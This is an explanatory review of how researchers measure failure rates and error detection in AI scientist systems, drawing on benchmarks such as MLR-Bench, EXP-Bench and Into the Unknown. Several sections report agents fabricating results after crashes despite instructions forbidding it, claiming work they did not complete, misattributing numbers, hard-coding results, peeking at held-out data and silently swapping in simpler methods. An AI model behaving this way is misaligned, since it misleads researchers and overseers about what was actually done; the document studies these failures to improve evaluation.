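# How often AI scientist systems fail, and how many errors they catch

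## What AI scientist systems do and what is counted

An AI scientist system is a language model with tools and instructions that carries out several stages of research with little human help. It plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results as a paper. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, say that these systems differ from scientific tools in coming up with their own ideas and testing them. AlphaFold is a tool that predicts the shapes of proteins from data researchers give it. Most existing AI scientist systems do machine learning research, where the whole experiment happens on a computer.

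An AI scientist system can produce a finished-looking paper within hours, but the paper may not be good. Evaluators test these systems in two ways, and the results of both are easy to misread. Some count how often the systems' work fails. Others count how many of the errors in a piece of research a system can find, because a system that caught its own mistakes would need less human checking.

### From idea to paper

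The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist in 2024. It is a convenient example because its developers have described every stage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions. One starts from working code that a person supplies, and the other writes its own code from scratch.

The language model first proposes research directions within a subfield that the user has named and outlines experiments for each. It then searches a database of papers to rule out ideas too close to published work. A weak search lets old ideas pass as new. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports that Sakana's system classified micro-batching, a well-established way of training models, as novel.

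The system then plans its experiments. The version with supplied code drafts up to five experiments and runs them in order. The other version starts with a rough first trial, then does tuning, the main experiments and finally ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure what each contributes. A plan can test the idea badly, for instance by using datasets where high scores come easily. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists this risk among the pitfalls of these systems.

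Next, the system writes the code. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a pipeline of six language-model agents. When the planned method proved hard to build, the coding agent replaced it with a simpler, more familiar one. They call this implementation drift.

The systems have more error handling for running code than for any other stage. When an experiment crashes, the version with supplied code sends the error message back to the model, which repairs the code and tries again, up to four times. The version that writes its own code keeps a tree of attempts and marks each as buggy or non-buggy. It then makes new attempts by repairing the buggy ones and improving the others. Both methods catch code that stops with an error, but they can easily miss code that runs to the end and computes the wrong thing.

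In the analysis stage, the model takes notes, draws plots and picks the attempt it will build on. If scores on the test data influence that choice, the chosen attempt's result is partly due to luck. Luo and colleagues found that test scores influenced the choice in both systems they examined.

The model then fills in a conference template, section by section, from its notes. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the model can report a wrong number at this stage. Fabrication means reporting a result that no experiment produced. Misattribution means reporting a number that exists in the logs (the recorded steps, code and outputs of a run) but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run.

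The last step is self-review. Sakana's Automated Reviewer writes five reviews according to the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and merges them into one verdict. Self-checks are often too lenient. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found systems accepting a narrow check as evidence that they had met a much broader requirement.

An error at one stage can affect the stages that follow. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, a single error in building the comparison method led to a series of simplifications, and someone who read only a finished paper would have seen the effects several stages after the cause. Tracing such an error to its source requires logs, which most developers don't publish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 20 had public code, but only nine came with the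 random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

Some newer systems no longer use a fixed pipeline. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a general-purpose coding agent that goes from question to paper using a long instruction document, with no purpose-built code to direct it. The agent still needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act over many steps. Evaluators test a model and its harness together, so a failure rate applies to the combination.

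### Who chooses the question

Systems called "autonomous" vary widely in how much they do without people. Fujimura separates three decisions: setting the research area, forming the question, and selecting which outputs to show. In the best-known demonstrations, people made the first and third. Sakana's users name the subfield, and Beel and colleagues had to supply working code, a research goal and two seed ideas before the system could run. Ding and colleagues found at least one point of human input in 21 of the 24 systems they examined.

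Fujimura's system gets one or two sentences about the area, writes its own candidate questions and picks one. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, a scientist instead supplies a published or forthcoming paper, a follow-up direction that nobody has yet pursued, and the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. The system then has to do the research.

Whether a system picks its own question matters when counting failures. If it does, a weak paper may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both, as Lee and colleagues point out. During development, Fujimura's agents proposed some questions whose answers followed from the definitions, and others whose answers couldn't be checked against any public data. A study of such a question can run without errors and be reported honestly but still be worthless.

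Small changes in wording also change which topics a system chooses. When Fujimura replaced an instruction to work on computer science with a hint towards societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions concerned societal problems. Two evaluators who let the same system choose its own question may therefore measure it on quite different work. Assigning the question gives every system the same task, which seems better for comparing failure rates, but it doesn't test whether a system can find a question worth asking.

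### What goes into a failure rate

A failure rate is a plain fraction:

failure rate = attempts that fail the criterion ÷ all attempts in the set

To calculate a failure rate, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one attempt, what counts as a failure, and which attempts to include. For example, Beel and colleagues report a failure rate of 42% because coding errors caused five of twelve proposed experiments to fail. The rate does not measure the quality of the other seven.

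Evaluators can measure failure rates per idea, per run (one attempt by one system at one task), per paper or per claim. Larger units tend to fail more often because they have more places to go wrong. Suppose each number in a system's papers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. An evaluator who counts each number as a claim gets a failure rate of 1%. A paper with 50 such numbers has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of containing no errors, so an evaluator who fails any paper with a wrong number gets a failure rate of about 40%. The 1% rate is useful to someone relying on a particular number, and the 40% rate is useful to an editor deciding whether to accept the whole paper.

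The criterion can be as low as "the code runs". An evaluator can also ask whether the paper is honest about the work done, whether its conclusions are correct, or whether it would satisfy an expert in the field. These criteria do not form a single scale, since an honest paper can describe a badly designed experiment, and a correct result can be too trivial for any expert to care about. Lee and colleagues therefore grade three things separately: integrity (the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims), completeness (the paper, code and records are all there) and sufficiency (the work meets the standard the scientist set).

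Alfaqeeh and colleagues use a program that tries to trace each number in a paper to the experiment behind it, and they acknowledge the limits of this check. If the program succeeds, the logs support the number, but the experiment may still be unsound. A failure shows even less, because human annotators could trace most of the numbers that the program could not. Counting every unverified number as false would give a much higher failure rate for the same papers.

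The easiest of these choices to overlook is which attempts to count. Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. The team had picked the three by hand from a larger output, partly because their code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. The count therefore excludes crashed runs, and two in three is not the failure rate for all attempts. The team disclosed this selection. Ding and colleagues found some such disclosure for 16 of their 24 systems. For the other eight, readers cannot tell how many attempts lie behind the reported result.

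To address this problem, Fujimura reported every run in a consecutive series of five, but still had to decide which runs to count. The series excludes 13 earlier development runs and includes a pilot run that Fujimura added after seeing three of the later results. The paper records this addition as a deviation from the original plan.

Retries also make the failure rate depend on what is counted. If an experiment crashes three times and runs on the fourth try, an evaluator would record three failures in four tries, but no failures if they counted experiments instead.

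### Rubrics and LLM judges

A computer can check automatically whether code runs, but someone has to read the paper to judge the other criteria. Evaluators usually break that judgement into a list of yes-or-no conditions, called a rubric. Rubrics come from educational testing and can also use graded scales. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls yes-or-no items atomic, because graders use each item to judge only whether a condition is met. One such condition might be that every number in the paper traces to an entry in the logs.

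Expert time is scarce, so the grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Lee and colleagues had their judge grade each paper four times and passed an item only if it was judged to hold in at least three of the four gradings. The failure rate also depends on how strict the judge is and how many items a paper must pass. Requiring a paper to pass every item produces more failures than requiring 90% of them, and Lee and colleagues report results under both rules.

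### Recall and precision

For the detection of errors the basic event is a match between something that a checker reports and something known to be wrong. The checker may be a language model with a prompt, a commercial reviewing tool, or an AI scientist system going over its own paper. A true positive is a report that matches a known error. A false positive is a report that matches none. A false negative is a known error that the checker did not report. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, use the standard formulas:

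recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of the known errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its reports that count as real.

In an invented example, a paper has 4 known errors, and a checker reports 10 problems, 2 of which match known errors. The checker has 2 true positives, 8 false positives and 2 false negatives. Its recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and its precision is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If it had reported 40 problems and covered all 4 errors, its recall would have been 100% and its precision 10%, and someone would have had to read 36 false alarms. Either figure alone can make a checker look good. Son and colleagues report that the best model on SPOT, their benchmark of published papers, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. It found about a fifth of the listed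 errors, and roughly one in sixteen of its reports matched a listed error.

The evaluator also has to define when an error reported by the checker matches a known error. Son and colleagues count a match only if the checker gives the right location in the paper and an LLM judge confirms that both descriptions concern the same error. A looser rule would raise both recall and precision, even with the same checker.

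Some of the 8 unmatched reports in the invented case may describe real errors that nobody had listed. If 3 did, the checker would have found 5 of 7 errors, and its recall would rise to 71% and its precision to 50%. Son and colleagues count every unmatched report as false because they judged from case studies that unlisted errors were very unlikely to turn up. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, declines to give a precision figure because the original papers had faults of their own that no one had assessed.

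An evaluator can measure a checker's precision by asking experts to judge whether each reported error is real. Measuring recall requires knowing the paper's errors beforehand, because the denominator includes the errors that the checker missed. Evaluators have found two ways to get that knowledge.

One way to measure how many errors a checker catches is to plant errors in an existing paper. The evaluator might flip a sign in an equation, change a number in the abstract so that it disagrees with the results, or delete the sentence that explains how the authors measured their main outcome. The evaluator then knows where each planted error is and can create as many as needed. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models insert errors that invalidate a paper's central claims, and collected 713 pairs of paper and error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI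 peer reviewers*, plant errors at three levels of severity and also give each checker an unaltered copy of every paper so that they can count false alarms.

Planted errors have two weaknesses. First, they may differ from the mistakes scientists make, in kind or in frequency, as Litvak and Zubeldia et al. both say of their own sets. The evaluator also partly controls how difficult they are. Litvak's first batch was so basic that the models caught nearly everything, and it took several more rounds to produce harder errors. Second, the paper may already contain a genuine mistake. A checker that reports that mistake but misses the planted one loses marks for a correct finding. Xi et al. tried to limit this problem by using only papers that had passed peer review at a major conference.

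The other way is to collect real errors that authors made and that were discovered later. Son and colleagues searched a collection of withdrawn papers and PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published work, and kept only errors that the original authors had acknowledged, which settles whether each error is real. The work is slow, and tens of thousands of candidate comments yielded only 91 errors in 83 papers. Withdrawal notes are also often vague about what was wrong. Because a list of admitted errors includes only those that a human reader has already noticed, recall on it doesn't measure how well a checker would find errors that everyone has missed.

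## Experiments that fail to run

The most basic failure of an AI scientist system is an experiment that never runs. The best-known rate for this is 42%, from Beel and colleagues' test of Sakana's AI Scientist. That figure is almost two years old, and the same test also supports rates of 57% and 75%.

### The 2025 test of Sakana's system

Beel and colleagues published their evaluation in February 2025. They used the version of the system that starts from supplied code and ran it with gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. A third-year computer science student on the team wrote the starting code, which trained one recommender algorithm, FunkSVD, on one dataset of 100,000 film ratings. The system's task was to find ways to make such algorithms use less energy.

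The researchers supplied two seed ideas and the system added ten. Aider, a coding assistant that also relies on a language model, could revise the code for each idea up to five times. The experiments for five of the twelve ideas never ran, often because Aider kept cycling through faulty versions of the same code. All five were among the ten that the system added. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate is wide, from about 19% to 68%.

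The system wrote a manuscript for each of the seven ideas that ran. Four manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, including settings and performance results. Four, not necessarily the same four, had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or a leftover placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". Sakana's own reviewer module recommended rejecting all seven.

Experiments never ran for 5 of the 12 ideas (42%), and 4 of the 7 manuscripts (57%) contained wrong or invented numbers. In total, 9 of the 12 ideas (75%) failed in one of these two ways. The main experiments cost $42 in model fees, which is $6 per manuscript, or $14 for each manuscript without wrong or invented numbers.

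Even the 75% figure leaves out experiments that run but test nothing. One of the seed ideas concerned cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data. In the usual k-fold version, a researcher splits the data into k parts and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing the model on it. The e-fold version saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts, e, that still gives a reliable estimate.

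In an experiment on e-fold cross-validation, Sakana's system planned to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout. It also did not rerun the k-fold version for comparison. The results made e-fold look superior, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can only save energy. Aider, the system's coding assistant, changed 818 characters of code in its first round and none in the next four. The code ran, so no crash prompted a repair.

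Another manuscript presented an algorithm as energy-efficient partly because its training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds. Memory use had gone up, and the manuscript did not discuss whether a one-second difference was meaningful.

### Other systems in 2025 and early 2026

Beel and colleagues tested one system, with one template and a 2024 model, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies report failure rates from 7% to 99.5%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they count.

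Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of their own system, CodeScientist, which writes each experiment with the help of a library of code examples. It generated about 2,000 ideas. An expert picked 50 that looked feasible and added brief comments, and the system then tried to build each one five times. Of these 250 runs, 59% failed. In 32% of all runs the system used up its 25 rounds of debugging, in 18% it hit a time limit, and in 9% the code was too long for the model to output.

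The 59% of CodeScientist runs that failed isn't comparable with Beel and colleagues' 42% of ideas, because CodeScientist tried each idea five times. If those attempts were independent, all five would fail for about 7% of ideas (0.59^5). The true share is likely to be higher, because a difficult idea is probably difficult on every attempt.

The expert had already removed ideas that looked infeasible, which probably lowered the failure rate. Experiments failed more often in an early pilot without human help. However, half of all runs ended at a debugging or time limit that the researchers had set, and some of these might have succeeded with a higher limit.

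The language model determined whether each experiment had finished successfully, so the other 41% of runs include faulty ones. CodeScientist flagged results from 19 of the 50 ideas as interesting. Outside reviewers read the papers, and one of the developers checked the code and tried to replicate the results with more samples. Only six of the 19 passed both reviews. In one rejected case, the system reported that an agent did better when it built and verified a graph of its surroundings, but the code built the graph without using it, and the agent picked its actions at random.

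*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest failure rate. It turns 51 published machine learning papers into 461 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. The best combination, the OpenHands harness with OpenAI's o3-mini, got everything right, with code that ran, in 0.5% of the tasks that the researchers checked for execution, or about two out of 420.

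Much more of the code passed a check that tested only whether it ran and produced the expected outputs. With OpenHands, the pass rate was 15.0% for o3-mini and 33.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even these figures may overstate how much of the code works, because Kon and colleagues found that incorrect or mock code can pass the check. Amazon's Nova Pro passed in 26.8% of its 56 checked tasks, but none of the code that passed implemented the experiment correctly.

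Many of the execution errors in EXP-Bench were mundane. Kon and colleagues report a prevalence of 29.4% for environment and dependency errors, such as a missing software library, and 23.8% for script and file errors, such as a missing model file. The figure was about 7% for missing set-up scripts and about 3% for errors in operations on arrays of numbers. The percentages for all stages of an experiment add up to well over 100, so they are not shares of a single total.

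The system in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is at the other end of the range. The paper tested it on 57 instances of medical machine learning research. Its experiments succeeded on the first run 91% of the time when it reproduced a published method, 93% when it developed an idea from supplied papers, and 86% when it started from an open question. That is 5, 4 and 8 failures out of 57. GPT-5 alone reached 72%, 60% and 75%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 40%, 49% and 53%. The system runs on general-purpose models such as GPT-5, so its lead over GPT-5 probably comes largely from the harness.

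Wu and colleagues counted a run as successful if training finished, the model's error fell without numerical breakdown, and the program saved a trained model. These conditions show that training was stable, but an experiment could meet all of them without testing the idea, for example because of a mistake like the one in the e-fold experiment. Wu and colleagues also attribute the high rates to repeated refinement, so the "first run" may not have used the first code the system wrote.

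Trehan and Chopra, of the research lab Lossfunk, took four ideas through their pipeline, and three failed. One failed at the execution stage, and the other two failed when the evaluation agent and the researchers examined the output. The failure rate was therefore 25% for execution and 75% for the whole process. The fourth idea became a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as first authors.

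One of the two later failures shows how hard it can be to distinguish code that didn't run from code that ran wrongly. Training had completed only 1% of its steps when it ran into time limits. In a case of implementation drift, the coding agent then treated the slowness as a bug and switched to a method that could run but no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra say that four ideas are too few to draw statistical conclusions about how common such failures are.

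### Scientific software in mid-2026

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, agents could debug code and manage computing resources without human help. In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted errors from the same period in more detail. They tested eight combinations of model and harness on 119 tasks from 98 software projects in 20 scientific fields. The agents had to repair or extend scientific software, which is only one part of what an AI scientist system does.

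An attempt succeeded only if the new code passed every hidden test. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 47.9%, and Qwen3.5 did worst, with 14.3%. The researchers examined the failed attempts and assigned each to one cause:

| Model | Failed attempts | Wrong scientific concept | Superficial repair | Incomplete repair | Failure to generalise | Did not run properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 11 | 4 |
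| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 | 18 | 13 | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 77 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Nex N2 | 90 | 31 | 14 | 23 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 23 | 14 | 48 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 102 | 26 | 15 | 33 | 28 | 0 |

A superficial repair removes the visible symptom but not its cause. An incomplete repair corrects one part of the software but leaves other parts inconsistent with it. In a failure to generalise, the code handles the agent's current case but breaks under other conditions where the same scientific principle applies.

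Only 4 of the 643 failures did not run properly. In the other 639, the agent's code ran but did not do everything it should. The agents could use public tests while they worked, and their average scores on those tests ranged from 93% to 100%, so passing them was weak evidence that a repair was correct.

Crashes were rare partly because Xu and colleagues gave the agents software that already ran, with the right versions of all its dependencies. The agents therefore avoided the execution errors that were most common in EXP-Bench. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* that this is why ready-made environments make execution look like a solved problem.

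Fei and colleagues studied 800 complete research runs, in which agents had to do more of the set-up themselves. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the faults that their judge recorded, but the judge recorded about 16 faults per run, so there was still more than one engineering fault per run on average. Not all of these stopped an experiment.

### Scientific, parsing and infrastructure failures

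Some attempts fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the research. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) separates three kinds of failure. In a scientific failure, the system gives a complete answer that is wrong. In a representation failure, the system gives an answer that the grading program cannot read. In an infrastructure failure, a technical fault, such as a lost connection to the model, ends the run before the system answers.

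Chauhan gave a coding agent observations from simulated worlds and asked it to work out the underlying law. In most of the completed runs, the law differed from the familiar one. For example, the force of gravity fell with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The reported results cover 23 of 60 planned runs. One run ended in an infrastructure failure, and the grading program could not read two of the answers. Of the 20 readable answers, ten predicted new observations accurately enough to pass. Chauhan also checked whether each answer had identified the underlying law. Only four answers passed both tests, so the other 16 count as scientific failures.

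Even on the prediction test alone, the failure rate depends on which runs stay in the count:

- With all 23 attempts included, 13 failed, or 57%.
- Without the infrastructure failure, 12 of 22 failed, or 55%.
- Without the two unreadable answers as well, 10 of 20 failed, or 50%.

The 50% is the most useful figure for studying how well the agent's answers predict new observations. Someone deciding whether to rely on the whole set-up needs the 57%, because a lost connection also leaves them without a result. Reporting separate counts helps both readers and shows what needs fixing. Early in the project, for example, the grading program failed on correct mathematics because it could not read notation such as superscript symbols. Chauhan repaired the program and regraded the saved answers without changing the agent.

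Counting infrastructure faults as agent failures can badly distort a result. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the researchers first counted as failures 30 episodes in which the connection to the model had broken. In another test, the agent's vision service went offline, and the grader marked the episode as a failure although the agent had correctly reported the problem. The researchers now rerun episodes with infrastructure faults.

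Timeouts are harder to classify. *KISS* (2026), a study of agents that run earth science simulations, classifies them as infrastructure problems, and *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists them as system errors. Jansen and colleagues count them as failed experiments. A run may be slow because the machine is slow or because the agent wrote inefficient code, so neither classification is right in every case. Excluding the 18% of CodeScientist runs that hit the time limit would lower its failure rate from 59% to 50%.

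Evaluators also need a rule for reruns, or they could repeat the failures and keep the successes. Chauhan allows a rerun only if an infrastructure fault left no completed answer, which rules out rerunning a wrong answer. The robotics researchers treat any episode with a fault in the vision service as inconclusive, even if the agent succeeded.

### Dropping crashed runs

An evaluator who grades only finished work leaves crashed runs out of the failure rate. If c is the share of runs that crash and f is the failure rate among the rest, then:

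overall failure rate = c + (1 − c) × f

Five of Beel and colleagues' twelve ideas crashed (c = 5/12), and four of the other seven failed (f = 4/7), which gives the 75% failure rate from earlier. Leaving out the crashed ideas gives a failure rate of f, or 57%. Leaving out crashes can never raise the failure rate, and it lowers the rate most when crashes are common. The effect is small when crashes are rare. For example, if Xu and colleagues had left out Claude Opus 5's four attempts that did not run properly, its success rate would have risen only from 47.9% to 49.6%.

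Dropping failed runs can also distort a comparison between systems, because some systems lose more runs than others. If runs on difficult tasks crash more often, the system that crashes most is scored on the easiest set of tasks. Chauhan warns that performance on a benchmark can look better simply because the difficult runs are missing.

In EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues did not test the code from every task. They discarded runs in which the agent had broken the rules, for example by opening the original paper or using fake data, and skipped others because the tests took too long. They tested 420 of the 461 tasks for o3-mini but only 235 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the tested tasks, Claude's code ran 33.2% of the time and o3-mini's 15.0%. If all the untested code had failed, the rates over all 461 tasks would have been about 17% for Claude and 14% for o3-mini. Some of that code would probably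 have run, so these are lower limits, but Claude's lead depends heavily on the untested tasks.

A crash can also lead to a false finding. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, describes an agent that concluded a method "doesn't scale" after its experiment ran out of memory. Further investigation showed that the code was building a large matrix it did not need. After this was fixed, the experiment ran and the method clearly beat the baseline. If the agent had stopped at the crash, it could have reported a negative result for a method it had never tested.

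## Papers whose results do not match the work done

When an experiment crashes, an agent may write up invented results as if the experiment had worked. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases, but there were only ten cases, all from Claude Code with a model from early 2025. Newer evidence from more systems suggests that many of the wrong numbers come from real experiments, but not the ones the papers describe.

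### Eight of ten tasks in MLR-Bench

Chen and colleagues built MLR-Bench from 201 machine learning research tasks taken from workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. They picked ten of these tasks by hand, most of them on trustworthy AI, and had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, run the experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data (95% confidence interval about 49% to 94%).

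The 80% rate is based on ten cases, but the paper's abstract mentions the 201 tasks and then gives the rate as 80% of "the cases", so a reader could easily take it to mean about 160 failures. Lee and colleagues later cite roughly 80% of "coding-agent tasks", and Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite about 80% of the cases inspected. Both descriptions are correct, but neither includes the number of cases.

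An LLM judge with access to the code and logs produced the count. It found more cases than human reviewers did because the code showed where the numbers came from. The human reviewers mostly read the finished papers, so they had to look for implausible results. For example, one reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

Readers could not easily tell from the writing that the work was unsound. When three models each wrote complete papers for the same ten tasks, their average scores were between 7.4 and 7.75 out of 10 for clarity, but between 3.35 and 4.05 for soundness.

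Chen and colleagues read the logs to find out how the made-up results arose. The agent had often run into an error or missing software that it could not fix. It then made up results instead of stopping or reporting the problem, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. An agent that does this can have a lower execution failure rate than one that reports the problem, because code that makes up data is easy to run.

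A second analysis used the same ten tasks to compare the version of Sakana's AI Scientist that writes its own code with MLR-Agent, a simple pipeline that Chen and colleagues built around Claude Code. LLM judges looked for four faults, and human annotators checked the evidence for each reported fault. Both systems faked experimental results in more than half of their papers, and just as often described methods that the code did not implement. Almost all the AI Scientist's papers had both faults. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited references that did not exist. The true rates could be higher, because the annotators did not search for faults the judges missed.

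### The results of Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, came out in October 2026 and tests much newer models. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers as tasks, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One task is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a way to train models of atomic forces with fewer random measurements. About half of the tasks are exploratory, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

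Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that stated every condition the judge would check. It had eight H200 chips (powerful data-centre processors) for six tasks and a 32-thread server for the other nine. It could use the internet and had no time limit. If an agent stopped without judging its own submission complete, the researchers relaunched it, up to five times.

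Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, which gave 135 submissions. None met all three of the benchmark's conditions: integrity, completeness and sufficiency. 114 submissions (84%) failed the integrity condition. Only one submission was complete, and none fully met the scientist's standard.

The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed the integrity check and how many had each of the three most common faults. A submission can have several faults.

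| Agent | Passed integrity | Integrity conditions met | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
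| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 21 | | 90 | 85 | 68 |

Less common faults included using held-out test data during development (23 submissions), misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) and misreporting a baseline's results (15). The judge recorded two submissions with hard-coded results, where the code contains the answer instead of computing it. These less common categories add one more fault for GPT-6 Astra, so the published categories do not account for all four of its failures.

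The 84% failure rate depends heavily on the rule that one broken condition fails the whole submission. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 integrity conditions in the published gradings, or 17 to 18 per submission. The submissions failed 469 of them, or 20%. If failures were independent, an agent that met each condition 97.8% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra did, would pass all of them in about two-thirds of its submissions, while an agent that met 65% would almost never pass. The six agents with no passes met more than half of their conditions, but they failed every submission even under the looser 90% rule.

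The completeness result is even more sensitive to strict rules. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. The missing items could be a timestamped plan from before the evaluation or a separate training log for each random seed, and a scientist might accept a paper without some of these. The judge recorded a missed scientific target in 83 submissions, so the other 52 fell short of the scientist's standard for other reasons, such as an incomplete method or a weak analysis.

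These results cannot be compared with human papers on the same 15 directions, because nobody has pursued those directions yet. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study in which a program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Statcheck tests a different and much narrower condition, so this does not give a human failure rate for Into the Unknown. It does suggest that human papers would also often fail a rule that allowed no errors.

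Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 tasks, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4, compared with none for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, but in a smaller sample, a judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 also gave OpenAI's agents the fewest failures. That judge passed twice as many submissions overall.

Submissions that passed the integrity check came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no measurable effect of run length after adjusting for the agent and the task. The difference arose mainly because weaker agents also tended to run for longer, so it doesn't show that agents lose track of their work during long runs.

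### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether agents mostly invent their data, as Lee and colleagues' results could suggest, by looking at which integrity conditions the submissions failed. Submissions failed conditions that compared the paper with the code 52% of the time, conditions that required numbers to trace to the logs 38% of the time, and conditions about hard-coded results only 1% of the time.

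Many of the discrepancies were small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. In a more serious case, the paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied.

Annotators then examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Forty-five were extraction errors or settings, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 matched the value in the agent's files for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and the annotators found no source for the other 6.

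In total, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were misattributed. The sample deliberately included many numbers that a checking program had already certified, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues reweighted it to represent all the numbers in the papers, which lowered the share to 81%.

The misattributed numbers show several kinds of mix-up:

- A paper reported an error of 0.045, but in the files this was a standard deviation from another run.
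- A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method belonged to the baseline.
- An average over three seeds was the result of a single seed.
- A quantum computing paper reported that its method multiplied the number of certain operations by 1.57. The only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing, without saving the calculation, so these six are not necessarily invented either.

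### Why searching the files is not enough

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to catch invented numbers by searching for each one in the agent's files. The search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other.

Searching the files for a reported number does not test whether the paper attributes it to the right method. If a paper gives the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's score, the search finds 0.9992 in the baseline's results and the claim passes the check.

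A reported number can also match something in the agent's files by chance. Papers round their results, so the search has to accept any value that rounds to the reported one. For example, 0.458 matches everything from 0.4575 to 0.4585. If the files contain 2,000 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability that none falls in that range is 0.999^2000, or about 14%, so the search would accept an invented result of 0.458 about 86% of the time. To measure the effect, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made each reported number wrong by adding 7 to its last decimal place, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

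These chance matches also make the four-in-five estimate less reliable. An invented number would usually match some unrelated entry, so an annotator could have labelled it as misattributed. The timing line may be such a match. A baseline's score reported for the proposed method seems much more likely to be a real mix-up. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but some of the 47 numbers may have been invented.

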